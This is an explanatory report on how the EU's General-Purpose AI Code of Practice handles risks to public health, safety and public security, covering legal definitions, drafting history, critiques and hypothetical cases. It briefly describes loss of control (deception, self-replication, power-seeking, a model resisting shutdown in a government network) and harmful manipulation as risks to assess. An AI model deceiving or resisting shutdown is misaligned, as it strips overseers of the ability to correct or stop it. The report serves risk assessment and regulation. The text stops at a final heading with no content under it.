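# Risks to Public Health, Safety and Public Security in the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI

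## What the Code says about public health, safety and public security

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of voluntary commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help these companies comply with the EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all of these companies. The Safety and Security chapter, from here on "the Code", is only for the few with the most advanced models.

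A company that signs the Code (a signatory) commits to search for large-scale harms that its models could cause, guided by five types of risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The first three cover most of what people call disasters, such as an explosion at a chemical plant or a blackout across a region. Neither the Code nor the AI Act defines any of them. A provider (roughly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) has to work out their meaning from the surrounding legal text and, with some care, from older EU law.

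### Which models the rules cover

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties on model developers for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, as the European Commission publishes it, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as matching or exceeding those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten million billion billion single steps of arithmetic. The Commission can also decide to add a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, sometimes after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

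In an early set of questions and answers, the European Commission said that training a model at the 10^25 threshold cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies were developing models in the systemic-risk class. A provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model's actual capabilities pose no such risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Releasing a model as open source does not take it out of the class, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on those guidelines. The EU kept the 10^25 threshold when it amended the Act in July 2026.

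*Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets out four duties for providers of these models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level from the model's development, release or use. They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks covers risks to public health, safety and public security because the legal definition of systemic risk includes all three.

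These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission.

### Signing and refusing

Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a formal European technical standard) is published. A provider that meets such a standard is presumed to comply with the law, to the extent that the standard covers its obligations. A code offers weaker assurance, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states among its objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory could therefore carry out every measure in the code and still, in principle, breach Article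 55.

On 1 August 2025 the Commission issued an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of the Act, as CADE reported in *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The AI Board, where the member states sit, also confirmed that the Code is adequate. Signatories mostly gain an easier relationship with the regulator. In its *General FAQ* on signing, the European Commission commits to focusing its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. Providers that do not sign must explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models.

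In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to prove compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two large Chinese developers, were not on the list.

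Meta publicly refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, objected in July 2025 to legal uncertainties and to "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Kroet (2025) reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. The Commission maintains that the Code creates no obligations and only helps providers meet those they already have. Kaplan's complaint about scope is weak for the three types of risk at issue here, because the drafters took their wording directly from the Act's definition. It is stronger for some of the examples the drafters attached to those types, such as "non-human welfare", which does not appear in that definition.

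Meta refused to sign the General-Purpose AI Code, but Article 55 applies to any Meta model with systemic risk exactly as it applies to OpenAI's. Two news reports from the summer of 2026 concern a different European code, on the labelling of AI-generated content. De Biase's *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (2026) reported that Meta had accepted that code, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) put the number of signatories at more than 180.

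### The definition of systemic risk

The definition is in Article 3(65), which the European Commission reproduces under *Article 3* in its online edition of the Act. Each clause of the definition narrows its scope.

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so an unlikely catastrophe can be as great a risk as a likely but milder harm.

The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. On a natural reading, this excludes dangers that much weaker models pose to the same degree. Article 3(64) measures capabilities against the most advanced models, so a capability that counts as high-impact one year may be commonplace and no longer qualify the next.

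The risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market", caused either by the models' reach or by "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on five things, including public health, safety and public security. Effects that a provider could reasonably foresee are enough, so nobody has to have suffered harm yet. Read literally, though, the definition treats damage to public health only as a cause of market impact, so a provider that has shown that many people could fall ill must still show a significant impact on the market. This wording fits the purpose of the Act, which includes improving the EU's internal market. The requirement is probably easier to meet than it looks, because a harm that closed hospitals or power stations in several countries would very likely affect the market too.

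Last, the risk is one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the model's developer through the firms that build products on it to the people who use them. The Act's grammar leaves some doubt about whether the risk, the effects or the impact must be able to spread. Samwald and colleagues settled this for signatories by writing "said impact" in the Code's version of the condition.

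Suppose a model gives dangerously wrong drug doses. If only one clinic uses it, patients may die, but the harm stays local. The same mistake can reach hospitals across the Union within days if the makers of several hundred medical products have built on the model. Even then, the provider would have to determine whether the danger comes from the model's advanced capabilities or would arise just as easily with an older model.

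### The wording of Appendix 1

Appendix 1 of the Code expands the definition into practical lists, in four parts. Appendix 1.1 lists the five types of risk. Appendix 1.2 gives three essential characteristics of systemic risks, all from Article 3(65), and six contributing ones, such as the speed of the harm and the difficulty of reversing it. Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk: 14 capabilities, ten propensities (tendencies of a model to behave in certain ways), and 13 affordances and other factors, such as the tools a model can reach and the number of people who use it. Several of these relate directly to physical harm, including the capability to control physical systems, unreliable performance, and access to critical infrastructure. Appendix 1.4 lists the four "specified" systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;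 loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

Appendix 1.1 lists public health, safety and public security as separate types of risk, so a signatory that considered only "public safety" in general would not have covered all three. The Code describes its five types of risk as "distinct but in some cases overlapping", so one risk can belong to more than one type. For example, contamination of a city's drinking water would threaten public health and safety, and perhaps public security too.

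The examples follow in a single sentence, and signatories "will draw upon" them when they compile their list of possible risks. The examples fall into three groups: risks *of* major accidents; risks *to* democratic processes, economic security, critical sectors or infrastructure, the environment, the public's mental health, non-human welfare, privacy, protection from discrimination, and free expression and information; and risks *from* false, hateful, violent, radicalising or illegal content and from concentrated power. These groups do not correspond to the five types, and the drafters did not assign any example to a type.

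Three examples fit the types considered here most naturally. Major accidents belong with safety, public mental health with public health, and critical sectors or infrastructure with both safety and public security. Other readings of the text are possible. For instance, violent or radicalising content could count as a risk to public security.

Much of the vocabulary comes from recital 110 of the AI Act. A recital explains a law's purpose and guides its interpretation but imposes no duties. *Recital 110*, in the European Commission's edition, begins its list of systemic risks with major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors. The Code keeps some of the recital's phrases, splits others and adds more.

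| Recital 110 | Appendix 1.1 of the Code |
|---|---|
| "major accidents" | "major accidents", as an example |
| "disruptions of critical sectors" | "critical sectors or infrastructure", as an example |
| "serious consequences to public health and safety" | public health and safety, as two separate types |
| "public and economic security" | public security as a type, economic security as an example |
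| no direct counterpart | "public mental health", as an example |

In the second row, the Code is broader than the recital, though the difference is easy to miss. The recital covers disruptions, meaning that a sector stops working properly, while the Code covers any risk to a critical sector and adds infrastructure. The recital mentions infrastructure later, where it refers to models that control physical systems, and it ends with the danger of a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city".

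### What other EU law can lend

Under the Code, signatories who are in doubt about Appendix 1 should interpret it in good faith, considering the probability and severity of harm and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). They must also follow any guidance from the AI Office. This rule does not mention other EU laws. Definitions in those laws can help a provider recognise a kind of harm, but they cannot determine whether the harm is systemic.

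"Safety" needs the most careful reading because people who work on AI use the word in a specialised sense. In the title of the Safety and Security chapter, "safety" refers to making models behave acceptably and "security" to protecting them against theft and tampering, but in Appendix 1.1 both words refer to the outside world. The closest guidance in the Act is Article 3(14), on safety components, which concerns danger to "the health and safety of persons or property". This suggests that risks to safety can include large-scale destruction of property as well as injury.

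The obvious source for a definition of "major accident" is the Seveso III Directive (2012/18/EU), the EU's law on industrial sites that hold dangerous substances. It defines a major accident as an occurrence, such as a large emission, fire or explosion, that results from uncontrolled developments at a covered site, involves dangerous substances, and seriously endangers human health or the environment, immediately or later. The Directive's threshold of serious danger and its focus on uncontrolled developments also suit recital 110, but its restriction to certain sites and substances does not. That restriction would exclude a mid-air collision or a train crash, and nothing in the recital suggests such a narrow meaning.

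"Critical infrastructure" is more clearly defined. Article 3(62) of the AI Act adopts the definition in the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (Directive (EU) 2022/2557), which covers assets, facilities, equipment, networks and systems, or parts of them, that are necessary for an essential service. An essential service is one that is crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment. Since the Code exists to help providers comply with the Act, a signatory would need a good reason to use any other meaning.

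There is no such link for "critical sectors". The most useful list is in the NIS2 Directive (Directive (EU) 2022/2555), on cybersecurity. One annex covers sectors of high criticality, among them energy, transport, banking, health, drinking water, digital infrastructure and space. Another covers "other critical sectors", such as food, chemicals, waste management and postal services. A provider can use both annexes as a checklist when looking for risks. But the EU drew them up to decide which organisations must secure their networks, so a disruption in a listed sector is not necessarily a systemic risk. For example, the second annex includes car manufacturing, but a week's stoppage at one car maker would not come close to being a systemic risk.

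"Public security" has the longest legal history of these terms, because EU treaties let member states restrict free movement on that ground and judges have had to decide what it covers. In *Campus Oil* (1984), Ireland had obliged importers of petroleum products to buy part of their supply from the country's only refinery, at a fixed price. The EU's highest court accepted that an interruption to oil supplies could seriously affect public security, since a country's institutions, its essential public services and even the survival of its inhabitants depend on oil. *Land Baden-Württemberg v Panagiotis Tsakouridis* (2010) concerned Germany's attempt to expel a Union citizen with criminal convictions who had been born in the country and had lived there for over 30 years. The Advocate General, who advises the court, proposed that public security should extend beyond protecting the state and its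 institutions to serious threats to a fundamental interest of society. The court held that it covers a state's internal and external security, including threats to essential public services and to the survival of the population, and that drug dealing by an organised group could be grave enough to qualify.

These cases give a provider a fair list of the interests that public security protects. They also support placing critical sectors under this type, because Ireland feared a failure of energy supply. However, the threshold in these cases is for deciding when a government may override someone's right to trade or to live in another country. The judges did not have to consider how large a foreseeable harm must be before a company has to plan for it.

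## How the three types relate to the four specified systemic risks

Measure 2.1 of the Code requires signatories to identify a model's systemic risks in two ways. Under point (1), a signatory compiles its own list of risks that could stem from the model, based on the five types in Appendix 1.1, and determines which are systemic. Under point (2), it adds the four specified risks from Appendix 1.4, regardless of the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes this as a two-track approach, with the four risks as a mandatory minimum.

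A company can consider major accidents, find that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, and stop there. But the Code treats the risk from biological weapons as already identified, so the company must develop scenarios for it, analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable, even if it is sure that its model would be useless to a terrorist. The analysis can be short, since the Code lets the depth of scrutiny vary with the risk. If the company judges a risk from its own list to be systemic, that risk goes through the same steps, but the rules for accepting it are looser.

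### The four definitions

In Appendix 1.4, Samwald and colleagues define chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks as those that come from enabling such attacks or accidents. These risks include significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the harm they could do, at any stage from the design of a weapon to its use.

Loss of control means humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The appendix lists possible origins, including misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication and power-seeking behaviour.

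Cyber offence is the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Here too, a model can lower barriers for attackers or increase the impact of their attacks, for instance by automatically finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them.

Harmful manipulation means deliberately distorting what people believe or do through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It targets either a large part of the public or individuals who make high-stakes decisions. The definition emphasises long exchanges and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

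Appendix 1.4 states that the four specified systemic risks are based on the five types of risk, so each should fall under at least one type. The table gives an example for each pairing of a specified risk with one of the three types considered here. These examples are not in the Code.

| Specified risk | Public health | Safety | Public security |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | An epidemic from an engineered pathogen | A release of toxic gas, by attack or accident | A terrorist attack with a radioactive device |
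| Cyber offence | An attack that shuts down hospitals | Sabotage of a chemical plant's control system | An attack on the power grid |
| Loss of control | Little direct overlap | An accident caused by a model that its operators cannot stop | A model that resists shutdown inside a government network |
| Harmful manipulation | A covert campaign against a vaccine | Little direct overlap | Deception of a minister during a military crisis |

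Of the four specified risks, CBRN overlaps most with the three types. The second draft of the Code explicitly linked loss of control to threats to public safety, and the third linked it to large-scale safety or security threats. The final definition describes only the loss of control itself, so signatories have to work out what harm could follow. The definition of manipulation mentions democratic processes and fundamental rights, so manipulation's connection to public security depends mostly on who the targets are.

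Critical infrastructure appears both in the definition of cyber offence and among the examples in Appendix 1.1. The risk of hackers using a model to cause a blackout falls under point (2), but the risk of grid operators causing one by following a model's mistaken advice falls under point (1). The provider has to identify that second risk itself, because it is not among the four specified risks.

### What the four leave out

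This report uses "unlisted risks" for risks that fall under one of the five types but are not among the four specified ones. Accidents without an attacker are probably the largest group. Suppose a railway uses a model to help plan its signalling, the engineers miss an error in the plan, and two trains collide. The collision involved no cyberattack or dangerous material, and the engineers never lost control of the model, because they could have corrected it or switched it off at any time. An ordinary mistake like this falls outside all four definitions. The case is less clear if a model that operates machinery departs from its instructions, because Appendix 1.4 names misalignment with human intent as a possible origin of loss of control.

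Many services can also fail together because they rely on the same model. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) calls this a single-model systemic risk, in which one fault disrupts hundreds of applications at once. The paper also describes failures across several models, which can occur when developers use similar training data or designs and their models share the same weaknesses as a result. The Code suits the single-model case better because it has each signatory assess the risks stemming from its own model. A signatory may know little about its competitors' weaknesses, although Appendix 1.3 lists interactions with other models as a source of risk.

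Harm to public mental health overlaps only partly with manipulation, which requires strategic distortion and a target. Large numbers of lonely people could become dependent on a chatbot, or long conversations could deepen some users' delusions, without anyone having set out to influence them.

The same is true of widespread bad medical advice. An unreliable model can give patients wrong doses without anyone planning to deceive them. Appendix 1.3 lists unreliable performance and a tendency to "hallucinate" (present invented information as fact) among the possible sources of systemic risk. The drafters therefore considered such failures, but a signatory will identify them only through point (1).

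### How the list shrank from six to four

The drafters presented their first version on 14 November 2024 (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025), the second on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). Over these months, they shortened the list of named risks and twice changed direction on how to treat accidents, public health and public security.

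| Version | Risks named for every signatory | Accidents, public health and public security |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Signatories may consider them |
| Second draft | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, illegal discrimination, loss of human oversight | Signatories commit to considering them |
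| Third draft | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Listed for "potential consideration" |
| Final text | The same four | Signatories commit to a search based on all five types |

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* came closest to naming the unlisted risks described above. Under the heading of infrastructure and system reliability, it asked signatories to consider major accidents, harm from malfunctioning models, harm from models that control physical systems, and single points of failure due to reliance on a few models. A separate entry covered any other risk with large-scale negative effects on areas including public health and safety or public security.

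The second draft also explained how the drafters chose the risks on their main list. Besides the legal definition and features such as speed and irreversibility, they considered whether major international frameworks recognised a risk, whether a model provider could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how. The list was therefore based on more than the severity of possible harms. A provider can test its model's knowledge of pathogens in-house, but the danger of a rail accident depends largely on how a railway uses the model. This is a fair reason for putting CBRN on a compulsory list before rail accidents, but a weaker one for not looking for accident risks at all, particularly when a provider can see better than any of its customers how many of them depend on the same model.

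The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) put the four "selected" risks in Appendix 1.1 and moved all others to Appendix 1.2, headed "Other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks". Public health, safety and public security shared a single entry there. Its examples were critical sectors, major accidents and critical infrastructure, and it no longer included malfunctions or single points of failure.

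Under Measure II.3.1 of the third draft, a signatory that could reasonably foresee another systemic risk from its model "shall additionally select" it, provided that the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The risks in Appendix 1.2 were therefore not quite optional, although critics called them that. But a signatory only had to consult the appendix "as appropriate", so one that did not look very hard would have foreseen few additional risks. The drafters' own notes also referred to additional risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

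### The dispute over which risks to name

The removal of discrimination from the main list caused more anger than any other change. In the third draft, the drafters said they considered some of the omitted risks serious but thought other laws dealt with them better. They cited the AI Act's chapters on AI systems (finished products, as opposed to the models inside them), the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

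A week later, the European branch of the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology examined these laws one by one in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). A product can contain a model with systemic risk and still fall outside the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Where those rules do apply, the product's maker only has to manage risks that it can reasonably reduce through design or by providing technical information, so a flaw in the underlying model may go unaddressed. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act binds only companies the EU has designated as gatekeepers.

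CDT was writing about fundamental rights, but most of this reasoning applies to accidents and health too. Of the laws the drafters cited, the Digital Services Act supports their case the most, because the assessments it requires extend to public health and public security, as Hacker and colleagues point out. But it would not cover a model that a hospital or a power company uses directly. The drafters could have made a stronger case by citing the EU's many safety rules for chemical plants, railways and medical devices. Those rules mostly bind the operator or manufacturer, though, and one operator cannot see that many others rely on the same model.

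CDT also criticized the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, which it thought would exclude most risks to fundamental rights. As a counterexample, it cited research finding that larger language models understood African-American English better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers. This shows that a harm that looks ordinary can still get worse as models advance, so a provider should check before dismissing it, although one such finding does not prove that discrimination generally grows with capability.

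Sixteen organisations and individuals, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19, made a broader complaint in *Civil society’s urgent warning*, a letter to the Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen. They argued that the third draft had replaced risk investigation and discovery with "an optional risk selection process by model providers". They also noted that outside assessors would look only at risks the provider had already identified. The letter concentrates on fundamental rights and child protection, but its point about assessors matters at least as much for accidents. If a company overlooked the danger of a shared failure in hospital software, the outside assessors would not examine it either.

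Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, argued in its comments on the first draft, *EU AI Act* (2024), that the list almost entirely missed the most likely source of systemic harm, which is unintentional damage from immature or inappropriate commercial use on a huge scale. Its main example was the global IT outage of 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Errors in AI-written code could cause something similar, and Hugging Face proposed a category for failures in critical settings, along with research on formal verification (mathematical proof that software behaves as intended). The outage shows that a routine mistake by a single supplier can disrupt services in many countries within hours, which is the kind of event that the four definitions leave out. AI did not cause it, though, so it does not show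 how likely an AI-related outage is.

In March 2025, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) went further, accepting only cyber offence, of the four selected risks, as concrete enough to measure and mitigate. It cited a study that found no immediate biological risk from the models of the time, objected that developers would define "harmful" and "manipulation" for themselves, and described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. The company asked the drafters to move these three risks to the optional list, at least until a review two years later. Its strongest argument, about fairness, was that small developers that rely on shared, open research cannot easily prove diligence on a risk that scientists have not agreed how to measure. Its evidence on the risks themselves is now outdated, because it described models far weaker than those of late 2026. The move also would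 not have helped with the accidents that the company had worried about in December, which would have stayed on the optional list.

### What the final text settled

The final text largely met the objection to optional risks. Signatories "will identify" systemic risks through a defined process that begins with a list based on the five types. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) likewise reads the text as requiring signatories to compile a list from Appendix 1.1. The drafters also separated public health, safety and public security into three types and added public mental health, which no draft had listed among its named risks.

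Other objections failed. The Code did not restore discrimination to the list of named risks, and a risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities to count as systemic. Nor did the Code demote any of the three risks that Hugging Face wanted demoted. It partly addresses Hugging Face's concern about outages, because signatories now have to draw on major accidents and critical sectors when compiling their lists. But it did not restore the second draft's wording on single points of failure, so a signatory has to identify that risk indirectly, for instance through Appendix 1.3, which lists the number of a model's business users as a source of risk.

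Hacker and colleagues see the final list as a compromise between those who wanted to focus on extreme dangers and those who wanted equal attention to harms that are already occurring. They think point (1) could bring the omitted risks back into consideration, but doubt that providers and the AI Office will consider the environment, discrimination or hallucinations in practice, because the focus is so clearly on the four specified risks. The same doubt applies to bad medical advice, which often begins with a hallucination. Hacker and colleagues also reluctantly accept that the legal definition excludes any risk that the most advanced models do not make significantly worse.

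Karathanasis raised a related worry about the drafts, summarised in Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*. The legal definition relies on vague terms such as "significant impact", so a provider might concede that a risk is serious but argue that it is not systemic. Under the final Code, providers cannot use this argument for the four specified risks, because those count as identified in any case. They can still use it for any unlisted risk, so the vagueness matters most for accidents, health and public security.

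The four specified risks may also shape what people outside the companies measure. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) compares models from nine developers and sorts its evidence by these risks. Its CBRN benchmark consists of requests for operationally useful help, and its cyber offence benchmark rates answers on a scale from flat refusal to complete, working attack code. Such tests are useful for the risks they address, but a model that does well on both could still give thousands of patients the wrong dose.

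## How a provider finds a systemic risk that the Code does not name

A signatory looks for unlisted risks, such as widespread dosing errors, under Measure 2.1(1) of the Code. It lists possible risks, analyses the characteristics of each, and decides which are systemic. It must do this at least before it places the model on the market.

Three hypothetical cases show how the steps work. In the first, an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on its own) operates a chemical plant and causes a major accident. In the second, emergency dispatch centres in several countries rely on the same model and fail together. In the third, a chatbot worsens the mental health of many users.

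### Compiling the list

The threshold for the list is low, because a risk qualifies if it "could" stem from the model and be systemic. All three cases would probably belong on it. The signatory starts from the five types of risk and the examples in Appendix 1.1, then considers several kinds of information.

One is general research that does not depend on the particular model. Samwald and colleagues suggest methods such as literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, interviews with experts, and surveys of how models affect people, including vulnerable groups. A provider worried about chemical plants could interview safety engineers, while one worried about its chatbot could talk to psychiatrists and users.

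The signatory also has to consider what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses, in which harm could have occurred but did not. A new model has no record of its own before release, so evidence from older models and competitors matters most then. For example, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report about a failure that any company with a comparable chatbot should consider.

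The signatory must also take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the panel of independent scientists, and initiatives that the AI Office endorses for this purpose. This lets the regulator draw attention to a risk that companies have missed, though the signatory still decides whether the risk is systemic.

The Code's recitals add a precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet assess fully. Signatories recognise that they should extrapolate from current adoption rates and trends in research and development. A provider whose agent runs two chemical plants today should therefore ask how many it might run in a year or two.

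### Testing each candidate

Under Appendix 1.2, a risk is systemic only if it has three essential characteristics. It must be specific to high-impact capabilities, it must have a significant impact on the Union market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale across the value chain.

The appendix also lists six contributing characteristics. These inform the decision, but the Code does not say how many a risk must have or how much weight each carries. The table applies them to the three cases.

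| Contributing characteristic | Chemical plant | Dispatch centres | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with capabilities, or appears only in the most advanced models | Yes, if only advanced models can run a plant | Depends on the cause of the failure | Uncertain |
| Grows with the model's reach | Yes, with the number of plants | Yes | Yes |
| Can materialise quickly | Yes | Yes | Usually builds up over many conversations |
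| Can set off other risks or chain reactions | Yes, at neighbouring sites | Yes, if hospitals are overwhelmed | Less likely |
| Hard or impossible to reverse | Deaths and contamination | Deaths | Suicides, and some lasting illness |
| A few events or people can cause disproportionate harm | Yes, one wrong command | Yes, one faulty update | No, the harm comes from many separate conversations |

The provider then looks for the sources of each risk, using the non-exhaustive list in Appendix 1.3. The sources at the chemical plant include the capability to operate autonomously and to control physical systems, access to critical infrastructure, unreliable performance and a low level of human oversight. The number of business users matters most for the dispatch centres, and the number of end-users matters most for the chatbot. The list also includes using a model in ways that do not match its capabilities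 or propensities, such as relying on a general chatbot as a therapist.

### An agent in a chemical plant

Running a plant's valves, pumps and temperature controls for weeks takes planning and reliable use of tools. If only the most advanced models can do this well enough for operators to use them, the risk looks specific to high-impact capabilities. Large-scale use depends on advanced capabilities because few operators would keep a system that failed its first trials. A careless operator could still install a weaker model, which might cause an accident sooner.

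The other two characteristics are harder to satisfy. An explosion at one plant could kill many people and still have little effect on the Union market. But if forty plants use the same agent, one flaw in the model could endanger all of them, and the authorities might have to shut them down at the same time. The provider therefore needs to know how many plants are likely to use its model and how similar their set-ups are.

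An AI agent that does well in one place may still fail in another. *Regulating AI Agents* recounts how Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine, which lost money partly because Claude sold metal cubes below cost. A second trial in Anthropic's offices, with better models and oversight tools, went much better. But the paper also reports that the same system lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console. These trials took place in 2025, so they are better evidence of how agents fail than of how often today's agents do.

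The Code's definition of CBRN risks includes enabling chemical accidents as well as attacks, so one part of this risk, a large release of toxic gas, may already count as a specified risk. In that case the provider has to assess it without first showing that it is systemic. An explosion of ordinary fuel is less likely to fall under the CBRN definition.

### Dispatch centres that fail together

Suppose dispatch centres in six countries use one model to rank emergency calls by urgency, and an update makes it rate some strokes as minor. Ambulances arrive late in all six countries on the same night. The harm has clearly spread across the value chain, and a failure of emergency care on this scale would probably have a significant impact on the market too.

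It is less clear whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. If the provider's servers had gone down, a much weaker model on the same servers would also have failed, and so would ordinary dispatch software. The risk from wrong ratings may be specific to such capabilities, because the centres may have trusted the model for usually judging calls better than their staff, and then dismissed the staff who would have noticed the mistake. The immediate cause would still be an error, but the centres would have depended on the model because of its advanced capabilities.

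Measure 2.2 requires signatories to develop scenarios in which a systemic risk might materialise, but lets them decide how many to develop and in how much detail. Formally, this step comes after the decision that a risk is systemic, but the dispatch case shows why a provider should sketch some scenarios earlier. Whether "dispatch centres fail together" qualifies as a systemic risk depends on what goes wrong. The scenarios also affect which tests the provider needs later. It would need to test backup systems for a server outage, and thousands of realistic calls in several languages for wrong ratings.

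### A chatbot that worsens mental health

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the shares of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of distress. The table converts these shares into numbers of people, using the figure of more than 900 million weekly users from OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 900 million |
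|---|---|---|
| Emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.35 million |

These numbers are rough. The percentages date from October 2025 and the user count from February 2026. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the rows would count them more than once. OpenAI also accepts some false positives to find more real cases. The figures cover the whole world, while the legal definition concerns the Union market.

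The main limitation is that the estimates count people who show signs of distress, whatever the cause. Many of them would have been ill or lonely without ChatGPT, and some may have got help from it. To show that the chatbot harms people, a provider would need to follow users over time or compare them with similar people who do not use it. Still, if it harmed only one in a hundred of the people in the second row, that would be 13,500 people in a week, which is enough reason to put the risk on the list and investigate it.

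The chatbot's reach is therefore clear, but it is again harder to establish whether the risk depends on advanced capabilities. OpenAI's own tests provide some evidence. On a set of difficult mental health conversations, its automated grading found that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the August 2025 version. Clinicians also found 39% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from the older GPT-4o.

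A rise from 27% to 92% between two versions of the same model suggests that this behaviour depends much more on how a company trains a model to respond than on how capable the model is. That counts against treating the risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. But OpenAI deliberately chose hard conversations and graded the responses by its own rules, and clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. The tests also measure individual responses, so they cannot show whether a more capable chatbot, with a better memory and a more convincing manner, leads people to rely on it more over several months.

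### What "specific to high-impact capabilities" means

On a narrow reading, a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities only if weaker models do not pose it, or pose it to a much lesser degree. A risk that weaker models pose to a similar degree would then not be systemic, however many people it affects.

The wording of the law supports this reading. The legal definition requires the link to high-impact capabilities. Impact on the market is a separate condition, and the definition mentions the models' "reach" only as a possible cause of that impact. Appendix 1.2 likewise makes the link to capabilities essential and treats dependence on reach as only a contributing characteristic.

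On a wider reading, a risk can qualify if a model's advanced capabilities are the reason so many people depend on it, even if each failure is ordinary. The examples in Appendix 1.1 best support this reading. Signatories have to draw on risks to non-discrimination and risks from false content, but much weaker models also discriminate and produce falsehoods, so these examples would have little purpose if the narrow reading were right. Appendix 1.3 also counts unreliable performance and hallucination among the sources of systemic risk, and these are weaknesses rather than advanced capabilities.

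The contributing characteristics also support the wider reading. One of them is that a risk increases with model capabilities. If the essential test already required this, Samwald and colleagues would not have needed to list it again as an optional characteristic. The recitals support the wider reading too, because they call for an interpretation that serves the purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and they include adoption rates as something to consider.

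The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) offers a parallel from outside EU law. It covers only risks that arise "at the frontier of AI capabilities". It drops bias and privacy, which the previous edition covered, but keeps unreliable performance and risks to human autonomy. This does not settle what the AI Act means, but it shows that experts can focus on the most advanced models and still take ordinary malfunctions seriously.

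Both readings fail if taken to the extreme. If reach alone were enough, the word "specific" would add nothing, and the recitals refer any doubt about Appendix 1 to the legal definition. If a risk had to be absent from all weaker models, even some of the four specified risks might not qualify, since weaker models can also help hackers and spread propaganda.

A better test would be whether the harm could not occur on a similar scale without the model's advanced capabilities. The chemical plants would pass, provided that enough of them used the agent. The dispatch centres would pass if they gave up their human backup because the model was so capable, but not if they chose the model because it was cheap and an older one would have served them equally well. The chatbot case can't be decided until someone compares how weaker and stronger models affect users over time.

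### What signatories publish

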